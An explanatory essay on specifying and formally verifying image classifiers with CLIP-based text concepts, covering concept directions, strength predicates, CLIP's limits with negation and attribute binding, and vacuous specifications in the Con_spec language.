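# Specifying image classifiers with text concepts read by CLIP

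## Why "a stop sign" is hard to put into a proof

Formal verification means proving, rather than testing, that a system meets a written requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and over the past decade researchers have applied it to neural networks. Image classifiers are an awkward case because the requirements people care about concern things like pedestrians, trucks and stop signs, while a proof can only use quantities that appear in a formula, and a classifier's inputs are pixels. One 2024 proposal is to name the thing in ordinary words and use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to turn the words into a vector that can be used in a formula.

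### What it means to verify a classifier

A classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Its input is a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue values of every pixel, so a 30-by-30 color image becomes 2,700 numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score.

Many analyses split this computation in two. The encoder turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, the feature vector, and the head turns the feature vector into scores. In a convolutional network, a common design for image work, the encoder is made up of many layers that detect visual patterns, and the head is the last few layers, which combine those patterns into scores. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) makes the proposal just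 mentioned and tests it on a classifier whose feature vector has 512 entries.

To verify a classifier, someone has to write down a condition on inputs, which picks out a set of images, and a condition on outputs. The claim to prove is that every image in the set gets an acceptable output. If f is the network, X the set of images and ψ the output condition, the claim reads:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

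The claim covers every image in X, and X usually contains infinitely many, so a finite test set can't check them all. A verifier, the software that checks the claim, instead looks for a counterexample, meaning an image in X whose output violates ψ. If it finds one, the claim is false and the counterexample shows how it fails. If it proves that none exists, the claim is a theorem about that network.

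A proof can rule out counterexamples among infinitely many images without checking each one. Suppose an image has only two pixels, p and q, which both range from 0.4 to 0.6, and the right label beats its rival by a margin of 2p − q. The margin is smallest when p is as low and q as high as possible, which gives 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. That is above zero, so the rival never wins. Some verifiers do something similar layer by layer. They compute a region guaranteed to contain everything the network can output on X, and check that the whole region lies on the safe side. If the region is too loose to decide, they split X into smaller pieces and try again. Others translate the network and the negated claim into one system of constraints and show that it has no solution.

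In practice, a verification tool can also run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the field's annual competition gives ten points for a proof or a valid counterexample, none for a timeout and minus 150 for a wrong answer. The best tool of 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This overstates how well it would do on an arbitrary network, because the people who propose the questions often shrink the networks to suit the tools (the two vision transformers in the set have two and three layers). On one deliberately hard set, the same tool settled 38 of 60. Still, the search for proofs and counterexamples works fairly well on networks of modest size, and deciding what to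 ask is the less developed part.

### Requirements that fit in pixels, and one that does not

The favorite question is local robustness. Take one stored picture x*, choose a small number ε, and require that

if no pixel value in x differs from x* by more than ε, then f(x) = f(x*).

The property to prove is that no change smaller than a given size alters the label. The input condition sets a lower and an upper limit on each pixel value, so a small picture with 2,700 values needs 5,400 simple inequalities, which a verifier can take directly. VNN-LIB, the standard language for such questions, expresses them in the same form. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the original version names the inputs X0, X1, X2 and so on and the outputs Y0, Y1 and so on, and writes a question as a list of comparisons among them. Their new version can also refer to several networks at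 once and to values in a network's hidden layers, but its basic vocabulary is still numbers and comparisons.

The competition's traffic-sign set shows how little a robustness proof covers. Its proposers trained three networks on a German collection of sign photographs with 43 classes. For each network they drew three test photographs at random and set five sizes of ε, which makes 45 questions. Proving all 45 would show that small pixel changes to at most nine photographs do not change the labels the networks assign. It would not cover another photograph of the same signs taken an hour later in the rain. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a paper on a verification tool, argues that the field remains centered on this kind of robustness and urgently needs ways to state richer requirements.

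Suppose we want to prove that a classifier never labels an image of a stop sign as a speed limit. The output condition is easy to write, since it only requires that no speed-limit label has the highest score. The input condition, "x shows a stop sign", is hard because it has to be written as a statement about pixel values. We could start by requiring a red octagon in the middle of the frame, but the sign may be in a corner, and from the side it is no longer a regular octagon. At dusk its red pixels have the values of brown, and a branch may hide half of it. Each repair to the formula admits some images that show no stop sign and still excludes others that do.

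In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) give the example of a network that drives a car and has to slow down as soon as a stop sign comes into view. Writing this requirement in terms of pixels would mean capturing the essential features of all possible stop signs, including their position, shape, angle and color. They call this extremely hard, if not impossible, and add that such a description would make machine learning unnecessary, because a programmer could turn it directly into a detector.

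They credit the "impossible" to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), which is a little more careful. It raises the question of what the specification could be for the module of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. Later it calls writing specifications for learned components "hard, even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test". Bollig (2026) still makes the same point about dogs and cats in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, including the remark that if we had such a description, we would probably not need the network.

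Verifiers usually accept formulas that can be checked on a given picture without any search, by plugging in the pixel values and doing the arithmetic. A formula of this kind that was true of exactly the pictures showing a stop sign would therefore be a perfect stop-sign detector.

It does not rule out partial descriptions, though. A formula that covers some pictures of a thing could support a useful proof without replacing the classifier. In one example from the competition, a set of indoor scenes, the input condition covers what a camera would see if it moved by something on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter. The proposers can write this condition down because they have a dense three-dimensional scan of each room and can compute the pixels from it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that other changes, such as a change in the weather, often cannot be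 described by a set of simple equations.

Seshia and colleagues suggested avoiding the problem by specifying the behavior of the whole car instead of the classifier. "Keep a minimum distance from any object" is a good requirement for a car, and it refers to distances rather than pixels. But proving that a car meets it still requires a model of the surroundings and of the images the camera produces of them, and the same paper lists modeling the environment among its five open challenges. The approach also gives anyone interested in the classifier itself only what the paper calls a "likely specification", inferred from examples of behavior.

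The classifier's own labels can't serve as the definition of a stop sign. The requirement would then be "whatever the classifier labels a stop sign, it does not label a speed limit", which is true of any classifier that returns one label. The definition has to come from something other than the network being checked. Xie and colleagues train a second network for this purpose, which they call a specification network. CLIP is a second network that already exists and accepts descriptions in English.

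### CLIP and the proposal

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, of the same length, so one can compare an image directly with a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet. They compared every image with every text in batches of 32,768 pairs, or about a billion combinations per batch, and adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the rest. Nobody had to sort the images into categories, because the text that came with each image served as its label.

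The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors a and b with n entries each,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) changes nothing, because only direction counts.

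Training CLIP to match pictures with sentences also gives a classifier for free. One writes a caption for each candidate label, embeds the captions, and picks the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine with that of the image. This is zero-shot classification, so called because the model needs no training examples for the labels in question. Take a photograph of a truck and three captions. The numbers here are invented, but the procedure is the real one:

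| Caption | Cosine with the image | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A photo of a truck. | 0.27 | 95% |
| A photo of a car. | 0.24 | 5% |
| A photo of a cat. | 0.18 | 0.01% |

The answer is "truck". The last column comes from multiplying each cosine by a factor that CLIP learns in training (100 here, the largest value Radford and colleagues allowed), exponentiating, and dividing each result by their sum. A gap of 0.03 between two cosines can therefore amount to a confident choice.

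The wording of a label affects CLIP's accuracy somewhat. The word "crane" alone could mean the bird or the machine, and whole sentences resemble CLIP's training texts more than single words do. Putting each label into "A photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs. The best CLIP model of 2021 classified 76.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, matching the original ResNet-50, a well-known classifier trained on the 1.28 million labeled examples that CLIP had not used.

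The same paper lists tasks on which zero-shot CLIP was quite weak, including recognizing German traffic signs, classifying satellite images and counting objects. So the original CLIP would have done poorly on the stop sign, the usual example in this literature. Mangal and colleagues ran their study on ten ImageNet classes of everyday objects and animals, which are easier for CLIP.

Their proposal applies the caption trick to properties other than the labels. Someone who knows the task names some concepts in words, say "wheels", "metallic" and "ears". CLIP's text encoder turns captions about each concept into a vector, the concept direction. The cosine between that direction and an image's embedding, the concept reading, measures how strongly the concept is present. A requirement then compares readings. For example, whenever the classifier answers "truck", the reading for "wheels" should be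 higher than the reading for "ears". CLIP's own image encoder is so large that including it in the proof would take a lot of computation, so Mangal and colleagues fit a simple map that estimates CLIP's embedding of an image from the classifier's feature vector. The statement to prove now concerns 512 numbers and some fixed directions, and the verifier can search for a counterexample among feature vectors instead of pictures. No one has to describe a wheel in pixels or label pictures that contain wheels. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) still use CLIP this way in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, and one reason they give is that adding a concept takes a few sentences and a pass through the text encoder.

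## Turning words into directions in CLIP space

A concept direction starts from the concept's name and a list of caption templates. Mangal and colleagues use 69 templates, including "a photo of a {}", "a blurry photo of the {}", "a sketch of a {}" and "a photo containing a {} object". The name goes where the braces are, so "metallic" turns the last one into "a photo containing a metallic object". CLIP's text encoder converts the 69 captions into 69 embeddings t₁, …, t₆₉, each with 512 entries, and the concept direction is their average:

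c = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t₆₉) / 69.

If v is CLIP's embedding of an image, the concept reading of that image is cos(v, c).

### Why an average, and why no labeled pictures

Each caption contains something besides the concept, so the embedding of "a sketch of a wheel" presumably reflects sketches as well as wheels. Averaging the embeddings keeps what the captions share and dilutes what only a few of them contain. Mangal and colleagues give a simpler reason for averaging, which is that one concept has many valid captions with slightly different embeddings. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues had averaged before them in *Text2Concept*, using the templates that Radford and colleagues wrote for ImageNet, and they call this standard.

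The average also makes the reading easy to interpret. If the image embedding and all the caption embeddings have length 1, then

cos(v, c) = (average of the 69 values cos(v, tᵢ)) / ‖c‖.

The reading is the image's average cosine with the captions, divided by the length of c, the average caption embedding. That length is 1 when all the captions have the same embedding, and it shrinks as they spread out. For example, two captions with embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) have an average of (0.7, 0.7), which has length 0.99. An image at (1, 0) has cosines 0.8 and 0.6 with the captions, so its reading is 0.7 / 0.99 = 0.71. When two concepts match an image equally well on average, dividing by this length gives a slightly higher reading to the one whose captions are more spread out.

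The templates suit nouns better than adjectives. "Metallic" and "hairy" produce captions like "a photo of many metallic" and "a drawing of a hairy", and only six of the 69 templates contain the word "object", which would make them grammatical. Moayeri and colleagues suggest other wordings for concepts that aren't things. For "in a tree", one can write "a photo of an object in a tree", or replace "object" with different class names and average over those too.

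Because texts and images share CLIP's space, a direction for a concept can be made from text alone, without labeled pictures. The older method trains a small classifier on pictures with and without the concept, so it needs a labeled set for every concept. Moayeri and colleagues tested directions made from a few sentences each on RIVAL10, a collection of photographs on which people have marked attributes such as wheels and ears. They scored each photograph for each attribute, using a classifier's features mapped into CLIP's space, and reached an AUROC of 0.8. This means that a randomly chosen photograph with an attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

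### Why a reading needs another reading beside it

CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in two separate cones. Researchers call this the modality gap, and it means that even a good caption is almost at a right angle to its picture. In the invented truck example above, the correct caption had a cosine of 0.27, or an angle of about 74 degrees, and the caption about a cat had 0.18, or about 80 degrees. The differences that matter fall within a narrow band, so a reading above a fixed value such as 0.25 for "wheels" doesn't necessarily mean that the image shows wheels.

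CLIP's training doesn't give a particular cosine a fixed meaning either, because it only rewards true pairs for scoring higher than mismatched ones. Adding 0.1 to all three cosines in the truck example would leave the probabilities unchanged.

The requirements of Mangal and colleagues therefore compare two readings of the same image. They call such a comparison a strength predicate and write it as, for example, wheels > ears. Any shift that affects all readings of the image equally cancels out.

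A shift that affects only one concept does not cancel when two concepts are compared. Suppose a photograph of a truck scores 0.21 for "wheels" and 0.22 for "ears", so the predicate "wheels > ears" fails. If the average photograph in the collection scores 0.18 for "wheels" and 0.21 for "ears" (all four numbers are made up), then captions about ears tend to be closer to photographs, whatever the photographs show. The truck scores 0.03 above average for "wheels" but only 0.01 above average for "ears".

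Canizales and colleagues, in their 2026 follow-up, use a correction of this kind, called mean-centering. They subtract the average image embedding, taken over the whole dataset, from each image embedding. From each concept direction they subtract an average text embedding, taken over the 13,000 most frequent words in a large set of image captions. Then they rescale everything to length 1. To see what this does to a comparison, let a and b be two concept directions, m the average image and μ the average text. Before the rescaling, the difference between the two centered readings is

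(v − m)·(a − μ) − (v − m)·(b − μ) = (v·a − v·b) − (m·a − m·b).

The text average μ cancels, leaving the raw difference for this image minus the raw difference for the average image, as in the truck example. Centering also gives the sign of a single reading some meaning. Canizales and colleagues use this sign, so their explanations can list "countryside" as negatively present in a picture of a ship. But centering also makes a reading depend on the collection. In a dataset of only trucks, an ordinary truck would read close to zero for "wheels". The 2024 study does not center, so its comparisons could be tilted in the way I described as favoring "ears".

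### Testing the readings on RIVAL10

Mangal and colleagues tested CLIP's readings before using them in proofs. RIVAL10 has about 26,000 photographs from ImageNet in ten classes, 21,000 of them for training and 5,000 for testing, and the study uses 18 of its attributes as concepts. A concept counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the training photographs of that class carry it. Every pair of one relevant and one irrelevant concept then gives a strength predicate that should hold for the class. Trucks have six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, which makes 72 predicates. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, print the full list of relevant concepts, and the counts add up to 522:

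| Class | Relevant concepts | Predicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 72 |
| Ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 65 |
| Equine | long snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 65 |
| Plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 56 |
| Dog | long snout, floppy ears, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Deer | long snout, horns, ears, hairy | 56 |
| Car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 45 |
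| Cat | ears, colored eyes, hairy | 45 |
| Bird | wings, beak, patterned | 45 |
| Frog | wet | 17 |

For each predicate, the authors measured the share of the class's test photographs that satisfy it. They published the shares for truck and car as colored grids without numbers. The shares for truck are consistently high except for predicates involving the concept "text", and the authors report similar results for car and the other classes.

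A count elsewhere in the paper shows what "high" means. The authors attempt proofs only for predicates that hold on more than 95% of the training photographs. For CLIP itself, this leaves 37 of 72 predicates for truck and 32 of 45 for car. Only 12 of the 72 truck predicates involve "text", so at least 23 of the 35 excluded do not.

Some of the shortfall comes from the test itself. Mangal and colleagues write that with ideal readings the predicates should always hold, but the 70% rule doesn't support this. "Tail" is not a relevant concept for cats, because too few of the cat photographs show one, so the predicates for that class include ears > tail. Even an ideal reading of a cat photographed from behind would violate that predicate.

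The test can also be too lenient. It checks whether readings fit a photograph's class, and CLIP already identifies classes very well, labeling 98.79% of the test photographs correctly as a zero-shot classifier. A reading for "wheels" that only measured how much a picture resembles a truck would pass easily, even on a truck whose wheels are out of frame. Checking readings against the marks on each photograph would expose this. The AUROC of 0.8 comes from such a check, though for a mapped classifier instead of CLIP itself.

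### Negation

CLIP handles negated captions such as "a photo with no stop sign" badly. Its similarity scores depend mostly on the things a caption mentions, so the direction for the concept "no stop sign" probably lies close to the one for "stop sign" and gives high readings on pictures that contain stop signs.

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, attribute the trouble with negation partly to the training data. A batch rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so a model can do well in training by matching only the content words. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that negation occurs in at most 0.7% of training captions.

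To test how well CLIP handles negation, Sammani and colleagues wrote 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier" and had CLIP search 25,000 photographs. A multimodal language model judged whether the top result showed the scene without the unwanted thing. The original CLIP succeeded on 44.9% of the queries. A version that other researchers had fine-tuned on 12 million image-text pairs with negated captions succeeded on 53.1%.

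CLIP's text encoder does represent negation. Sammani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the encoder's intermediate values to tell 4,000 ordinary captions from negated versions of them, and it was at least 99% accurate in all three CLIP models they tried. They then shifted the intermediate values along the direction the classifier had found, which raised the success rate to 54.3% without any fine-tuning. This is about level with the fine-tuned model, which comes out slightly ahead with a smaller judge. But little of the information about negation reaches the final cosine, which is all that a concept reading uses.

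Attempts to fix how CLIP handles negation have been fragile. On ten queries about odd scenes, such as a giraffe that is not outdoors, the original CLIP ranked a correct picture first for six, two fine-tuned versions for five, and the steered version for eight. Ten queries are too few to settle much, but *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) also finds that fine-tuning can make CLIP worse. Models tuned on captions that deny something the picture shows do worse than the original CLIP on captions that deny something truly absent, and vice versa.

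*HANCLIP* (2026) reports that many newer models still score near chance on multiple-choice questions with negated captions. With its fix, the best model ranks the right picture first 46.29% of the time, up from 43.75%. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the limitation lies in how these models relate images to text, and that missing data is only part of it. The modest gain from 12 million extra pairs fits that view.

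A specification can avoid negated captions by negating a comparison between readings, for example by requiring that stop sign > tree is false. But this only requires "tree" to read at least as high as "stop sign", which may well be true of a picture with a large tree and a small stop sign. Comparisons between readings therefore cannot directly state that a thing is absent.

### Which attribute belongs to which object

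*BindCLIP* (2026) explains that a single similarity score for the whole image barely separates captions that differ only in which object has which attribute. For example, "a green car beside a red house" and "a red car beside a green house" contain the same words.

*Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) includes a controlled test with pairs of images and captions. A pair counts as correct only if the model gets both halves right, so random guessing scores 25%. In choosing captions for images, CLIP scored 10.1% when the captions differed in color, 8.8% for material and 2.8% for size. We should expect scores this far below chance if binding hardly affects the cosine, because the same caption then has the higher cosine with both images and the model gets exactly one of the two right. Comparing parts of the image with parts of the caption raised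 the color score to 69.4%, but the material and size scores stayed below chance.

Larger differences in wording are easier. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that SigLIP, a later model of the same type, picks the true caption over a false one 86.7% of the time when the false caption replaces an attribute and 71.5% of the time when it swaps two attributes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

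The most useful evidence on progress comes from Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*. They built captions from detailed annotations of 5,000 photographs. In one test, a model had to rank the true caption above four copies with a changed attribute, such as a white sofa in place of a dark brown one. They estimated how much the success rate drops with every further attribute in the caption. In another, they compared success on a whole caption with success on all its pieces taken one at a time ("There is a sofa in the image", "There is a dark brown sofa"). These are the results for captions made of objects and attributes, in percentage points:

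| Model | Lost per extra attribute | Lost by combining the pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCLIP | 3.76 | 2.39 |
| SigLIP 2 | 3.21 | 12.65 |
| Perception Encoder | 4.00 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 3.31 | 11.94 |

OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and the other three models date from 2025 and 2026. I see no steady improvement here.

Perception Encoder loses almost nothing by combining the pieces, but it loses the most for each added attribute. SigLIP 2 and the Qwen model recognize the pieces but lose about 12 points on the whole caption. The columns measure losses, so they don't rank the models by overall accuracy.

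Most concept captions name a single thing, so swapped attributes do not arise in them. Problems arise when a requirement combines concepts. Because each reading describes the whole picture, a wooden cart in front of a steel fence can get high readings for both "wheels" and "metallic". Combining them in one caption, such as "metallic wheels", brings back the binding problem. Mangal and colleagues mention combined concepts such as "wheels and metallic" as future work, but the results above suggest caution in using them.

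### Written text and look-alike concepts

Mangal and colleagues single out only one concept, "text", as a failure. A year later, Hu and colleagues found the same problem when they mapped a classifier's features into CLIP space and read the concepts there. The comparisons text > tail and text > horns often fail even on trucks that the classifier labels correctly. The map can't be the whole explanation, since CLIP's own readings fail too. Perhaps captions like "a photo of the text" match a photographed page better than a company name on a truck, but neither study tested this.

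Writing in an image can also distort CLIP's readings of other concepts. In a 2021 demonstration, a paper label reading "iPod" made CLIP classify the apple it was attached to as an iPod. CLIP might similarly score a van too high for "mane" if "horses" is painted on its side. Neither study of concept readings included misleading writing. Gandhi and colleagues tested only objects, attributes and relations, so their results don't show whether newer models handle such writing better.

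Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the method in *Attack logics, not outputs*. They argue that similarity in a space like CLIP's brings in the ambiguity of language and is imprecise for similar terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon". This distinction matters for traffic signs because German stop signs are octagons and speed limit signs are circles.

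They give no measurement, but a short calculation shows why the worry is reasonable. If the image embedding v and the directions a and b have length 1, the difference between the two readings is v·(a − b), which can't exceed

‖a − b‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(a, b)).

The readings along two directions can differ by at most 1 if the directions have a cosine of 0.5, and by at most 0.2 if the cosine is 0.98. The smaller this limit, the more easily a bad photograph or an error in the alignment map can reverse the order of the readings. The comparison could still be right every time, but checking that would take captions for both shapes and a few hundred pictures of signs.

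The 522 predicates include a few close pairs, such as ears > floppy ears for cats, but the published grids cover only truck and car. SigLIP's 86.7% on replaced attributes is the closest figure for a later model, but it combines similar-looking replacements with easy ones.

Ambiguous words also seem to cause problems. Hu and colleagues found that, for trucks, metallic > tail often fails while tail > beak often holds. CLIP apparently gives trucks a high score for "tail", possibly because they have tailgates and tail lights.

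### Using only the concepts that pass

Mangal and colleagues respond to such objections by verifying only concepts that CLIP represents well. They also expect the readings to improve as vision-language models grow, but evidence on negation and binding so far supports this only weakly.

The rule is sensible, but it limits what one can specify. Someone asked to describe a stop sign would probably mention the color red, the eight sides and the word STOP. A high reading for "red" may come from a car next to the sign, nobody has tested whether CLIP can tell octagons from circles, and "text" has already failed on trucks.

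RIVAL10 has about 2,100 training photographs per class, so a predicate can pass the 95% threshold and still fail on about 100 of them. Those failures could all be trucks seen from the front at night, which would make the reading unreliable in conditions where someone might want a guarantee. The share is also measured on RIVAL10, and it could be quite different for frames from a car's camera.

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that concept methods for CLIP lack statistical rigor, which makes it hard to validate a concept or compare methods. They propose testing whether structure found in the embeddings is real and reproducible. A direction built from the word "wheels" also needs to be checked against photographs in which someone has marked the wheels.

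## Writing specifications as comparisons between concepts

Once some concepts have passed a check against photographs, a specification still has to connect them to the classifier's answers. Mangal and colleagues define a small logical language for this, which they call Con_spec. It has two kinds of basic statement. One is the strength predicate, written in full as >(x, con₁, con₂) for two concepts and an image x. The other is predict(x, c), which means that the classifier gives x the label c. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine them into longer expressions, so the whole grammar fits on one line:

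E ::= >(x, con₁, con₂) | predict(x, c) | ¬E | E ∧ E | E ∨ E

A ⇒ B ("if A then B") means ¬A ∨ B, so it is false only when A is true and B is false. When the image x is clear from context, wheels > ears is short for >(x, wheels, ears).

### When a formula is true

Whether a formula is true depends on the classifier f, the image x and the function rep, which supplies the concept readings. The predicate wheels > ears is true if rep gives "wheels" a strictly higher number than "ears". The statement predict(x, truck) is true if "truck" alone has the highest score, so if labels tie for the highest score, predict is false for every label.

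A classifier satisfies a formula e, relative to rep and an input region B, if e is true for every image in B:

(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if and only if, for every x in B, e is true of f, x and rep.

B can be the set of all possible inputs, a smaller region, or a finite set of test photographs, in which case "satisfies" only describes a test result. Local robustness fits this definition without any concepts. B is then the set of all images within ε of a stored picture that the classifier labels c, and the formula is predict(x, c).

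The function rep can be anything that turns an image into a number for each concept. Mangal and colleagues use cosines with CLIP's concept directions, but they note that each concept could have its own neural network instead. The same formula can be true under one choice of rep and false under another.

Con_spec formulas contain no numbers, so they can't require a reading above 0.25. They can use only the label and the order of the readings. If two images have the same label and rank the concepts in the same order, the same formulas are true of both, however faint the concepts are in one of them. Hu and colleagues form all 18 × 18 = 324 pairs of the RIVAL10 concepts. Of these, 18 compare a concept with itself and are always false, and the other 306 form 153 pairs of opposites. Leaving ties aside, the label and 153 comparisons therefore determine which formulas are true of an image.

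### Concepts first or prediction first

The stop-sign requirement from the beginning now takes one line:

hasCon(x, stop sign) ⇒ ¬predict(x, speed limit)

Here hasCon is shorthand for a series of strength predicates. It is true if the named concept has a higher reading than every other concept on a list. With the list "stop sign", "speed limit sign" and "tree", hasCon(x, stop sign) stands for

stop sign > speed limit sign ∧ stop sign > tree.

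If the classifier has separate labels for different speed limits, the requirement needs one ¬predict for each of them.

Mangal and colleagues mostly check formulas that start from the prediction, such as

predict(x, truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

With the concepts first, the stop-sign formula has the usual form of a verification question, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) writes as P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) for every x. It restricts the classifier's output when the concept condition holds. A counterexample is an image for which "stop sign" has the highest reading and the classifier outputs "speed limit".

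The truck formula requires that CLIP score "wheels" higher than "ears" for every image the classifier labels "truck". Any image with that label that fails this condition is a counterexample. Mangal and colleagues see such formulas as a way to check that the classifier labels images "truck" for the "right" reasons.

But a classifier's answer can satisfy such formulas and still be wrong. Suppose a classifier mistakes ships for trucks. Four of the six concepts relevant to trucks (metallic, rectangular, long and tall) are also relevant to ships, and of the twelve concepts irrelevant to trucks, only "wet" is relevant to ships. So 4 × 11 = 44 of the 72 truck comparisons should hold for ships too. Of the other 28, twelve rank "wheels" above an irrelevant concept and twelve do the same for "text", whose readings have already proved unreliable.

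A ⇒ B is equivalent to ¬B ⇒ ¬A, so the truck formula also means that the classifier must not answer "truck" if "ears" reads at least as high as "wheels". Whether the concepts are necessary or sufficient for the answer matters more than which of these two forms the formula takes. In Dankworth and colleagues' traffic sign example, "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign" gives a sufficient condition, and "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign" gives a necessary one. In the truck formula, wheels > ears is a necessary condition for answering "truck". A classifier can meet every necessary condition for "truck" by always answering "cat", and every sufficient condition by always answering "truck".

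The stop-sign requirement also amounts to a necessary condition, namely

predict(x, speed limit) ⇒ ¬hasCon(x, stop sign).

This is a weak condition, since any concept on the list can meet it by reading at least as high as "stop sign". A stronger formula in the style of the truck example is

predict(x, speed limit) ⇒ speed limit sign > stop sign.

If "speed limit sign" is on the list, a proof of the stronger formula also proves the stop-sign requirement, because a concept counts as present only if it scores higher than every other concept on its list. Mangal and colleagues say they also tried formulas with concepts first, such as hasCon(ears) ⇒ ¬predict(truck), but they give results only for formulas with the prediction first. By the same argument, a proof that wheels > ears holds whenever the classifier predicts "truck" would also prove the ears formula, as long as "wheels" is on the list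 for "ears".

### What hasCon depends on

Suppose a street photograph scores 0.25 for "stop sign", 0.22 for "tree" and 0.26 for "street" (invented numbers). If the list contains only "stop sign" and "tree", hasCon(x, stop sign) is true, and the classifier must not answer "speed limit". Adding "street" to the list makes hasCon false for the same photograph, so the classifier may give any answer.

Each added concept is another that "stop sign" must read higher than, so a longer list can only reduce the number of images for which hasCon is true. If the list contains only "stop sign", hasCon is true of every image, and the requirement forbids the answer "speed limit" altogether. If the list is so long that some other concept always reads higher, hasCon is never true, and every classifier meets the requirement. Adding a single name with exactly the same concept direction as "stop sign" would have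 the same effect, since neither could read strictly higher than the other.

So the stop-sign requirement gets easier to prove as the list grows, and a person who wants a proof can get one by adding concepts. In other positions a longer list has the opposite effect:

| Position of hasCon | Effect of a longer list on the requirement |
| --- | --- |
| In the "if" part | Easier to satisfy |
| In the "if" part, after "not" | Harder to satisfy |
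| In the "then" part | Harder to satisfy |
| In the "then" part, after "not" | Easier to satisfy |

Logicians call an "if … then" statement vacuously true when it is true only because its "if" part never holds. "If there is an elephant in this kitchen, it is asleep" is true of most kitchens. The main example of a concept-first specification in the paper by Mangal and colleagues turns out to have this defect when one applies the definition of hasCon literally. It concerns a classifier with the labels cat, dog, bird, car and truck, and a list that contains "metallic", "wheels" and "ears":

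hasCon(x, metallic) ∧ hasCon(x, wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(x, ears) ⇒ predict(x, truck) ∨ predict(x, car)

The specification is meant to require the classifier to label a metallic thing with wheels and no ears as "truck" or "car". But hasCon(x, metallic) requires metallic > wheels, and hasCon(x, wheels) requires wheels > metallic. No image can meet both conditions, so every classifier satisfies the specification, including one that labels every image "cat".

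Hardware engineers have long faced the same problem. Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new chip design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with an efficient way of detecting such passes in 2001, and says that commercial model checkers, which prove properties of such designs, now include a vacuity check as standard. Those checks evaluate a formula together with a particular system. The truck-or-car example is vacuous for every classifier, so one can find the flaw from the formula alone. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* pursues this kind of analysis.

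For Con_spec, a verifier can search for an image in B that makes the "if" part true. If it proves that there is none, the specification is vacuous on B. If it finds one, the specification isn't vacuous, but it may still apply very rarely. For the stop-sign requirement, it would be more informative to count how many photographs that people have marked as showing a stop sign make hasCon(x, stop sign) true.

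### Leaving out the relevant concepts

To avoid the contradiction in practice, Mangal and colleagues typically restrict the list to concepts that are irrelevant to the image x. "Metallic" and "wheels" are both relevant to a truck, so they are no longer compared with each other.

The restriction does not repair the third condition, ¬hasCon(x, ears). If "ears" is the only irrelevant concept on the list, it has no rivals, hasCon(x, ears) is automatically true, and the "if" part again never holds. If the list also contains "beak" and "wings", the condition means that "beak" or "wings" reads at least as high as "ears", which isn't a sensible way of stating that a truck has no ears. The authors presumably have something like this in mind:

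metallic > ears ∧ wheels > ears ⇒ predict(x, truck) ∨ predict(x, car)

This version isn't vacuous, but it is too strict. A photograph of a bird shows no metal, wheels or visible ears, yet the three readings still have some order. If "ears" is lowest, the correct answer, "bird", violates the specification. Requiring "metallic" and "wheels" to beat "beak" as well would exclude most birds from the "if" part. In general, the list needs a competing concept for each kind of picture that the "if" part should exclude, which conflicts with the reason for keeping the list short.

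It is also unclear how to tell which concepts are irrelevant to an unseen image. The RIVAL10 study defines relevance by class, based on how many training photographs of the class carry the concept. "Ears" is therefore irrelevant to trucks, even if a particular truck has a dog leaning out of its window. This works tolerably for the formula predict(x, truck) ⇒ wheels > ears, because the formula names the class and its author can look up which concepts are relevant to trucks.

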